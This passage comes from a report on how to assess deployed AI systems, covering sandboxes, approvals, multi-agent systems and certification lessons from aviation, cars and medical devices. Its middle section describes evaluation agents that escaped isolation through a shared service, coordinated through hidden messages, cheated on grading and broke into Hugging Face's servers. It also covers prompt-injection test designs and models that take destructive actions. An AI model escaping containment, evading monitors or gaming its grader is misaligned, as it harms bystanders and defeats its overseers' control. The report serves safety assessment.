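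The tests should also fit the agent's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), for a model that writes software, includes standard tests of harmful conversation but says they don't reflect the real-world risk of a coding tool. A more relevant test measured whether the model preserved changes the user had made. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such changes. Before the test, it trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, rewarding the model for leaving those edits alone.

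### Testing the product with its sandbox and approvals

The Codex card separates the safety measures OpenAI trained into the model from those it built around the model. The model-level measures include refusing to write malware, resisting planted instructions and avoiding destructive actions. The main product-level measures are a sandbox and network controls. In OpenAI's cloud, the agent works in an isolated container with network access off by default. On a user's Mac or Linux computer, the operating system blocks the network and restricts edits to the project folder. A planted instruction might still cause the model to try to send the user's code to a stranger, but the attempt would fail with the network off. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.3-Codex also has a separate section on product measures.

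Users can loosen these limits by allowing particular websites or the whole internet for a project, or by letting a command run outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Testers who try only the default settings learn little about how the agent behaves for a user who has turned everything on, so they should also try the loosest settings that many users are likely to choose.

It isn't always obvious whether a safeguard belongs to the model or the system. OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent to ask before it buys something or sends an email, although this looks like a feature of the product. A planted instruction that takes over the model might therefore also stop it from asking. By contrast, the product's "Watch Mode" automatically pauses the agent on a sensitive site, such as a bank account, if the user stops paying attention or leaves the conversation. The assessor should ask what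 enforces each safeguard, and count it as independent of the model only if it works when the model misbehaves.

OpenAI reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and considers this an underestimate. The figure was 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions. OpenAI also reports that the agent passed all eight manual tests for accidentally sharing sensitive data. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass eight in a row about one time in 17.

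None of these figures measures whether people read the request before agreeing. A nurse who has approved 200 routine emails may approve the next one without looking. Testers should hide a few bad requests among many ordinary ones and send them to real staff over several weeks, since a short test full of attacks would keep everyone alert.

Before ChatGPT agent's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it at both levels, from individual model responses to the whole product, according to OpenAI. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. Repeated testing matters because both the model and the system around it keep changing. When OpenAI found a new class of injection attacks on its Atlas browser, it shipped a retrained model and stronger surrounding safeguards together, so its earlier results for both were out of date.

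Claims about product safeguards should be narrow enough for testers to check. For example, OpenAI says its protection for links aims only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, and doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

### Reporting the difference

The report should give the two results side by side and show which safeguards account for the gap. Suppose testers send the ward's agent 1,000 emails with hidden instructions to send out patient records:

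| | Plain scaffolding | Product as the ward uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Larch tries to send records | 120 | 80 |
| The list of permitted addresses blocks the message | No list | 50 |
| A nurse rejects the message | No approval | 24 |
| Records leave the hospital | 120 | 6 |

The failure rate falls from 12% to 0.6%, and the product's standing instructions account for the first drop, from 120 attempts to 80. The breakdown also helps predict the effect of removing a safeguard, which the 0.6% figure alone would not. Without the nurses, 30 messages would get out. Without the address list, all 80 would reach the nurses, and 16 would get out if the nurses still caught four out of five.

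The product can also be worse than the plain version, so testers shouldn't assume the second column will always be lower. For example, a memory feature could let an instruction planted on Monday affect a task on Friday.

OpenAI has published a comparison of this kind, though only as a ratio. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it reported that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during hacking tests can drop more than 100-fold with the production ChatGPT scaffolding and standing instructions. The word "can" suggests a best case. OpenAI gives neither underlying rate in that post, and it changed the scaffolding and instructions together, so readers can't tell which helped more. The improvement also doesn't apply to API customers who write their own scaffolding and instructions.

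The same comparison would be useful for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to stay within the scope researchers set. If the model stays within scope only when the standing instructions are present, a customer who rewrites them could lose the protection without realising it. If the model also stays within scope without the instructions, the protection comes from the weights and is more likely to carry over to a customer's setup.

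### When the test is itself a deployment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, where agents have to exploit flawed software to retrieve a hidden answer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype. In updates to its first notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype.

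The test computers had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internet-connected internal service for installing software. Agents exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to work alone. An internal team had noticed some of this in late May, during training. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

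In early July, the service crashed under the agents' activity. OpenAI's security team closed some of the holes and rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the messages. The evaluations then resumed, and within days the agents found new ways to communicate and get online. Some then searched other companies' systems for answers. They broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

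The agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given, not acting on a planted instruction or a malicious user's request. Many of those tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating but kept hacking because they wrongly inferred that the grading software would require more.

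Instructions from others did have an effect later. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". When agents can exchange messages, those messages belong in the inventory as untrusted inputs.

An inventory would have shown that a single shared service stood between the agents and the internet. Even if it had not revealed the flaws, some of which were previously unknown, it would have given staff a reason to treat unusual activity on that service as an emergency.

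The incident shows that heavy elicitation may produce a more dangerous setup than any customer will ever have. Testers have to remove refusals and filters because these change the model's answers. But they can reduce the danger by keeping isolation, monitoring and a rule for stopping the run, which contain or watch the model without hiding legitimate ability.

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques using what it had learned from the incident. It now requires such monitoring for all trial-and-error training and all evaluations that use tools, once a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff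 must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, a severe alert like the one on 27 June would stop the run by default.

Outside testers had similar problems that summer, and OpenAI (2026) described two cases. The AI Security Institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. At Irregular, a security testing company, a configuration error left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

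Better isolation would probably have prevented Irregular's case, but the institute had deliberately left the connection open and mainly needed clearer rules. OpenAI says it will review how it decides the scope of such tests, requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, credential handling, monitoring, when to stop, and who must be told when something goes wrong. Testers should agree on all of these before the first run, and the assessment should cover bystanders as well as the laboratory.

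The European Commission may soon have to decide how far EU law applies to this kind of testing. It is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

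The EU's AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, although legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research.

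## Assessing systems built from several models

In the Hugging Face break-in, one agent went ahead with an attack after another posted "GO". Testers who studied either agent alone could easily have missed this, because the behaviour depended on both. Many products now combine several models on purpose, and their assessors face the same problem.

Such a product is a *compound AI system*. According to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), the term first appeared in a 2024 Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research post by Zaharia and colleagues, which described a trend of developers getting better results from such systems than from single models. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses the post's definition of a compound AI system as one that tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components. One model with a search tool therefore counts. Fine-tuning a model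 doesn't make it a compound system, because that only changes the model itself.

### Routers, checkers and teams

A *router* sends each request to one of several models. The *International AI Safety Report* uses GPT-5 as an example of a model, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls it a "unified system". At launch, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. A tester who sent thousands of prompts from one ordinary account could have tested the smaller versions without noticing. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, so the same test a month later might have reached a different mix of models. Safeguards can act as routers too. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers redirect a request to Claude Opus 4.8, the chat stays on Opus until the user starts a new one, according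 to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*.

Other systems pair a model that produces work with something that checks it. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic began translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents also checked one another's statements. These checks matter because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the statement it proves is the intended one.

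Teams of agents can be much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours, starting from 60 statements and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access, but they all shared a database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

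### Five steps at 60%

Suppose a hacking task has five steps and Larch gets each one right 60% of the time. It then finishes the whole task about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), far below the developer's threshold of finishing half of such tasks. Suppose a second model is added that can tell whether a step worked but can't carry out any step itself, so it finishes no tasks alone.

If Larch may retry each failed step once, a step fails only when Larch gets it wrong twice, which happens 16% of the time. Each step now succeeds 84% of the time, and Larch finishes the task 42% of the time. With two retries, each step succeeds 93.6% of the time and the whole task 72%. In general,

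chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*r* + 1))^*n*

where *p* is the chance of getting a step right on one try, *r* the number of retries and *n* the number of steps. Neither model passes the threshold, but the two together pass it easily.

A router can have the same effect without any retries. Suppose Larch is 95% reliable on three of the steps and 20% on the other two, while another company's model is 20% reliable on those three and 95% on the other two. On its own, Larch finishes 3% of tasks and the other model fewer than 1%. A router that sends each step to the better model finishes 77%.

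The 42% and 72% figures assume that the tries are independent, that the checker catches every failure and never rejects good work, and that a failed step can be repeated. The last assumption may not hold in a real attack, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The table shows what happens when one of the other assumptions fails.

| | No retries | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
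| Independent tries, perfect checker | 8% | 42% | 72% |
| The checker catches only half the failures | 8% | 19% | 23% |
| One step in five is beyond Larch however often it tries | 8% | 24% | 30% |

In the last row, Larch gets the other steps right 75% of the time, so its average per step is still 60%. But retries can't raise its chance of getting all five steps right above 33% (0.8⁵), so it never reaches the threshold.

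Agents that run on the same model often fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents, all starting work at the same time, gave a piece of the project the same name. In another experiment, over half the agents chose to build one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures. Testers can measure this tendency by counting how often Larch succeeds on a second try after failing the first. The figure would be 60% if the tries were independent, and 37.5% in the case shown in the last row of the table.

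Proofs and exploits are easier to check reliably than laboratory protocols, so assessors should worry more about repeated attempts in cybersecurity than in biology.

Teams don't always beat single agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents that didn't communicate found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Inside that code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The result is therefore poor evidence that cooperation makes agents better at finding flaws, but since the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, it is good evidence that a test can miss a lot by restricting where agents look.

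In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the facts needed to choose correctly divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) also found in *Worse Together* that groups of simulated users did worse in all four test environments when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone. A developer that relies on several agents to review dangerous work should therefore test whether the group catches more than one agent would.

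### Safe parts in unsafe combinations

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse combinations of models even when each model is safe by itself. Later work has extended the finding to agents and their components.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves mathematically that two agents can together gain a forbidden ability that neither can gain alone. This happens when the forbidden ability requires two others at once. For example, if one agent can read patient records and another can send email outside the hospital, neither can leak the records alone, but together they can.

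*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that nobody can certify agents one at a time. Suppose a pair of agents were safe exactly when both were on an approved list. If agent A is safe with agent D, and agent B is safe with agent C, all four must be on the list. But A and B could still be unsafe together. Although this argument rules out a perfect list, a cautious one is still possible. A hospital could approve only agents that can't send anything outside, though it would lose some useful agents.

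*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often such combinations turn up among *skills*, packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. Of 1,520 skills from one public registry, 651 passed a check for dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading files and also sending data out. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills, 22% failed the same check when their permissions were combined. When people reviewed a sample of the warnings, they judged only about 18% to be real risks. That still implies thousands of risky pairs that scanning skills one by one would miss.

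The same study tested whether agents would act on such a combination. When asked to download and run a suspicious program, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least began to comply in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the skills didn't cause the behaviour. The choice of model mattered much more. A safety result for a set of skills therefore doesn't carry over to a different model.

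Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents whose memory, instructions and tools change over time. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. Across three benchmarks, 43 of the 1,411 pairs of updates that had each passed alone were unsafe in combination. Another 18 sets of three updates were unsafe although every pair within them was safe.

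The failure rate was 14% on one benchmark and 1.5% on another, so it depends heavily on the tasks. Zhang and colleagues used only Qwen3-32B, and current models may fail at quite different rates. But none of the updates came from an attacker, so ordinary maintenance can cause these failures.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting it runs in. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

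*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that DeepMind didn't make clear whether its claim was about the weights, the model with scaffolding or the whole deployment. Using public information, the reviewers mapped a realistic internal deployment with 11 components: the person who sets the task, the person who reviews the work, the scaffolding, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the language model, the access rules, the connection to tools, the monitors, the logs and the process for handling incidents. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

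A model could need less stealth and awareness within a system than DeepMind assumed, because the other components could supply the abilities it lacks. Prompts, stored notes and tool output may give the model a lot of information about where it is running. Scaffolding may link individually harmless file reads and settings changes into a sequence that no monitor flags.

The review reports no test of an assembled system, so it shows a gap in DeepMind's argument, not that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning openly. Some of the missing components, such as access rules and monitors, make harm less likely, so a fuller assessment might have strengthened DeepMind's case. Still, the reviewers' main point is right that a claim about what a deployed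 system can't do needs evidence about that system, and they judged DeepMind's tests to be only weak evidence for such a claim.

### Mapping, joint tests and retests

An assessor should begin with a map of the system like the reviewers'. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) gives a simple way to draw one, with a point for each module and an arrow wherever one module's output becomes another's input. For an agent, Khoo and colleagues suggest including the model and its instructions, tools and memory, as well as how agents are connected, who may do what, and what the monitoring covers. The map should also include people and the version of each part.

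Suppose the hospital now uses several models to produce its discharge letters. A router sends simple cases to a small model and complicated ones to Larch, another model checks the doses against the patient's record, and a pharmacist approves unusual doses. When someone replaces a part of this system, an earlier test result still applies only if the test didn't include that part and the part couldn't have affected the result.

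| Part replaced | Results that carry over | Results to get again |
|---|---|---|
| Larch | The small model's error rate | Larch's error rate, and how many of its errors the checker catches |
| Router | Each model's error rate on a fixed set of cases | Which cases each model receives |
| Dose checker | Both writers' error rates | How many errors the checker catches, and how many it shares with the writers |
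| Pharmacist's approval rule | All tests of the software alone | How many wrong doses reach patients |

Replacing one model in a system can change the share of mistakes that a checker catches, even if the checker stays the same, because the new model may make different kinds of mistakes. The whole system therefore has to be tested again after every replacement.

The next step is to test the points where one part of the system passes work to another. Testers can give the receiving part bad input and see what it does. They might put wrong doses into letters, or add a line telling the checker that the pharmacist has already approved the dose. They might also word a complicated case so that it looks simple, to see whether the router sends it to the weaker model.

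In an Anthropic test of how agents work together, one agent had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

Connections between different companies' software need particular attention. *AgentRFC* (2026) argues that *protocols*, the rules that programs follow to exchange messages, can lose their security properties when a bridge connects two of them. For example, a hospital's agent may trust a supplier's server that quietly passes requests to a third company. Harmful text from that company then reaches the agent through a source it trusts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* notes that monitoring several agents would be much like monitoring one if the monitor could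 read every agent's context, but that agents often belong to different parties.

Finally, testers should run the whole system on the tasks in the threat model. Joint tests can't replace this, because 18 of the failures Zhang and colleagues found needed three parts at once. The reviewers of DeepMind's case also recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in ability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. DeepMind had said its case would cover immediate successors within four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable.

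### Too many combinations

A developer could object that nobody can test all the combinations. An agent with ten memory entries, ten instructions and ten tools has 300 possible pairs and 1,000 possible triples, taking at most one item from each group. With 100 items in each group, there are more than a million combinations, and one new tool adds 10,200.

The objection is a good reason not to test every combination, but most combinations don't matter. Testers can start from a harm and look only for combinations that could cause it, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out. Wang and colleagues' scanner checks each new skill for such combinations in under a millisecond. About four in five of its warnings are false, and it checks for only ten dangerous patterns, so it is best used to choose which pairs people should examine.

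Zhang and colleagues reduce the work further by examining only the items that a change could affect. Their software predicts which items might interact and checks a risky combination when the agent is about to act on it. It checked 20% to 34% of actions and left at most 1.27% of the tested combinations unsafe. That rate may be low enough for accidental failures, but an attacker who can try repeatedly would find the remaining ones, so the system still needs to block the most harmful actions outright.

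These methods work when the assessor can list the system's parts, but Larch's developer can't list every model that an attacker might combine with Larch. The developer can still test Larch together with the strongest models that anyone can download, giving each model the steps it does best, and repeat the test when a stronger one comes out.

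## How aviation, carmaking and medical devices certify parts and wholes

Aircraft makers, carmakers and medical device companies also build products from parts that other firms designed, and they can't test every combination either. Their regulators have decades of experience deciding how much a part's approval should count once the part is installed.

### Engines and whole aircraft

In the United States, a company that designs an airliner needs a *type certificate*, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA also issues airworthiness approvals, which certify that an aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

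An engine gets its own type certificate. According to the FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines*, it must then meet the installation requirements for the kind of aircraft it is going into. For some smaller equipment, the FAA sets a minimum performance standard and authorises companies to make articles that meet it. The FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* states that this authorisation doesn't cover installing the article. Installation needs a separate approval, based on the requirements for a particular aircraft model.

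The separate approval matters because the same failure can be harmless in one aircraft and deadly in another. Engine makers rate failures by their effect on the engine. The FAA's *Guidance Material for 14 CFR § 33.75, Safety Analysis* (2007) classifies a complete loss of thrust, on its own, as a "minor" effect, because the engine maker may assume that the aircraft can still fly under control. The FAA can revisit that assumption when it certifies the aircraft.

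The engine maker has to write its assumptions into its safety analysis and its installation instructions. These assumptions might cover fire extinguishers, cockpit warnings, or the reliability of a safety device that another company supplies. For large airliners, the aircraft maker must then provide an overall safety assessment of the engine installation. According to the FAA's *AC 25.901-1*, this assessment has to meet the same rule as assessments of other aircraft systems, except for a few failures such as a burst engine rotor.

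### How severity limits probability

That rule permits a failure to be more likely when its effects are mild. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the scale, with probabilities averaged over each hour of flight:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
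| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

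(1 in 1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 75 million hours in total. At the permitted rate, a given catastrophic failure would have about a 7% chance of happening at least once in that time.

The FAA doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It also counts a set of failures as a single failure if the applicant can't show that they are independent. Two sensors that ice up together, for example, would count as one failure.

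The FAA describes the numerical values as guidelines, and a design that meets them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA lets applicants rely partly on a disciplined design process, which must be more rigorous when a failure would be more severe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a modified version of an older airliner, with larger engines. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the small horizontal wing at the tail to push the nose back down.

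In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157. On both flights, one of the sensors that measure the angle of the wing gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. On the Indonesian flight, it did so more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots didn't fully counter the last few commands.

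Boeing had considered false activation of MCAS before the FAA certified the aircraft. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing rated false activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. Certification rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one, so Boeing could let MCAS act on one sensor.

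Boeing checked its assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the false reading that would make MCAS do this. On the accident flights, that reading also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to recognise several problems at once, instead of the single problem presented in the simulator.

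The FAA also commissioned a review from a panel of its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains why the assumed pilot response looked safe. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three to react. MCAS moved the tail surface 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move only slightly more than one degree in those four seconds. On the accident flights, the first automatic movement lasted 9 or 10 seconds. The panel found no studies that supported the guidance, and noted that a test pilot knows which failure is coming.

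On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, switched off the automatic trim and landed. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing assumed, but a rating of "major" required them to do so reliably.

Boeing had designed MCAS for high speeds, but in March 2016, during development, it decided to extend the system to low speeds. Pilots tried the revised version in a simulator, and Boeing left the rating unchanged. The panel found that Boeing hadn't updated some of the certification documents to describe the change. Boeing had reused parts of the safety analysis for the older 737 and never assessed MCAS as a complete function. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, so FAA staff struggled to see what it could do.

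The rules for modified aircraft contributed to this. Boeing had to reassess the areas it changed and the areas those changes affected, but not the rest of the aircraft. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, and that the process worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects or their effects on pilots. It recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews.

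The FAA's review (2020) listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the tail surface as the first three safety issues. The software responded to a high reading as its designers intended, so a test of MCAS alone could have passed. The danger came from the faulty sensor, the other alarms and the pilots' workload. The FAA's 2024 guidance follows an instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times.

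### Car parts and their assumptions of use

Carmakers and their suppliers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers start with a hazard in the vehicle, such as steering that turns without a command. They rate it by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorously they must develop the parts involved.

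A chip maker may not know which cars will contain its chip, so it can't do this analysis for a real vehicle. The standard lets it develop a *safety element out of context*. The maker imagines a plausible use, works out the safety requirements for that use, and designs the chip to meet them. It then gives customers a list of *assumptions of use*. For example, the maker of a chip for power steering might assume that a separate circuit will cut power to the motor within 50 milliseconds of an error signal.

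Chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* says the system integrator, the company that builds the chip into a larger system, must verify and fulfil every assumption. For software, Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* says the integrator checks that the target system matches the assumptions and that the software's specification matches what the vehicle function needs. The integrator then checks that the software runs correctly on the target hardware and tests it there. If the car takes 80 milliseconds to cut the power, the carmaker has to change the car, get the chip maker to redo its analysis, or buy another chip.

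A reusable part often includes features that a particular car doesn't need, and these can still cause harm if something switches them on. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, has a subsection on deactivated code in these parts.

Meeting ISO 26262 isn't the same as getting approval for a car. In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle as a whole before the carmaker can sell it throughout the EU, though the authority can accept earlier approvals for systems and components, such as brakes or lamps. In the United States, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. Under both systems, the carmaker remains responsible for the finished car, even if its suppliers have certified their parts.

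McDermid and colleagues compare the assessment of a car part as a "safety element out of context" to the tests that AI developers run on general-purpose models, since both take place before anyone knows how the product will be used. The comparison is useful, but unlike the car part, a model's score on a virology exam doesn't come with a list of conditions for customers to check.

### Medical devices and agreed changes

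The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly judges finished medical devices, each for an *intended use*. Companies that only supply components to device makers generally don't need clearance of their own. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, which includes having the same intended use. The highest-risk devices need a stricter approval, usually with clinical evidence.

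If the FDA clears a program to help radiologists spot strokes on adults' brain scans, that clearance doesn't cover marketing it for children's scans, even if the code is unchanged. The maker's intentions, as shown by its claims and conduct, also help determine whether software is a medical device at all. A product sold for diagnosis probably is a medical device, even though a general chat service built on the same model may answer medical questions without being one.

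Device makers often include *off-the-shelf software*, such as an operating system or a database, that another company developed. The FDA's guidance, last revised in 2023, leaves the device maker responsible for the device's safety even though the maker doesn't control how the software was developed. The maker should tell the FDA which version it uses, what the software does in the device, how the maker knows it works, and how it will keep track of versions. For riskier devices, the FDA recommends auditing the software developer's methods. If the maker can't do this and serious hazards remain, the software may not be suitable for the device.

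A device maker that uses Larch through an API would struggle to meet these requirements. It can test Larch's answers on its own cases, but it probably can't audit Larch's training. It also needs a promise that the version it tested will remain available.

Makers of AI devices want to keep improving them with new data, but a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to accept a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker gets agreement to specified changes before making them. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, a plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

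The maker of the stroke program might propose to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol could require the retrained version to find at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than the cleared version. The plan lets the maker release a retrained version without another submission, but only if it passes. Extending the program to children would fall outside the plan because it would change the intended use.

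### What AI assessors can borrow

Model developers could publish assumptions of use as chip makers do. These would be more useful than general advice to use a model responsibly, because a customer could check each one and find that it was false. Suppose Larch's developer supplies such a list and the hospital checks it for the discharge-letter product:

| Developer's assumption | What the hospital finds | What the hospital does |
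|---|---|---|
| Patient notes are in English | One note in ten includes another language | Tests those notes separately, or excludes them |
| A qualified person reads each letter before it goes out | Nobody does so at night | Holds letters until morning |
| The developer's filter is switched on | A contractor turned it off for questions about poisons | Switches it on, or repeats the safety tests without it |
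| Each patient's record fits in Larch's context window | Records for long stays don't | Sends those letters to a doctor |

The hospital also has to reassess how serious Larch's errors are, as aircraft makers do with engine failures. Confusing two drugs with similar names is a minor error in a student's essay but can kill someone if it appears in a discharge letter. A developer's average error rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so the hospital should decide which errors are catastrophic on its wards and test for those.

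The 737 MAX simulator tests are a reason to reproduce the causes of a failure as well as the failure itself. If a child's record contains the wrong weight, Larch calculates the dose from that weight, the dose checker uses the same weight and finds no error, and the pharmacist sees a dose that has passed a check. Pharmacists who catch most wrong doses planted in letters might miss this one, so testers should put the wrong weight into the record and run the whole process.

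Change control would improve on a rule that starts a new assessment only when the developer considers a change "significant". Larch's developer could state in advance which updates it expects to make, which tests each must pass and which changes need a full review. It should compare every update with the version it originally assessed, because if each version could score one point lower than the last, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without failing a test. The hospital could use a similar plan when its supplier replaces Larch, as long as it can keep the old version until the new one passes.

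The rule against single failures can also be applied to AI. It is stricter than OpenAI's standard, under which one safeguard can be enough to address a route to severe harm. An aviation engineer would ask what happens when that safeguard fails. McDermid and colleagues reason similarly about *deference*, the idea of relying on a trusted AI adviser's judgment that another model is safe. If both models were trained on the same data, they may have the same limitations, and the FAA's approach would treat their shared mistakes as one failure.

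### Models without a fixed use

A regulator can judge whether a stroke program is accurate enough because its purpose is known. Larch has no single purpose, and may write a poem and explain a blood test within a minute. Most customers will break its developer's assumptions of use if they are narrow, while broad assumptions will give the hospital almost no information.

Larch's other abilities are also harder to handle than unused features in a car part. A chip's designers can list its features and show that one is off, but the hospital can't disconnect Larch's ability to write malware because it isn't a separate block of code, and a planted instruction might trigger it.

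Regulators can avoid part of this problem by assessing the discharge-letter product for its stated use, with Larch as a component. That covers accidents on the ward but not someone using the same model for an attack, so the tests of dangerous ability from earlier sections are still necessary. EU law also places some duties on the makers of general-purpose models, whatever products contain them.

### Failures that are hard to count

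The aviation scale depends on a list of failures and a count of flight hours. For a chatbot, it isn't obvious what to count. Failure rates per message, per user and per year will give very different impressions, and people may not notice a harmful answer or agree that it was harmful.

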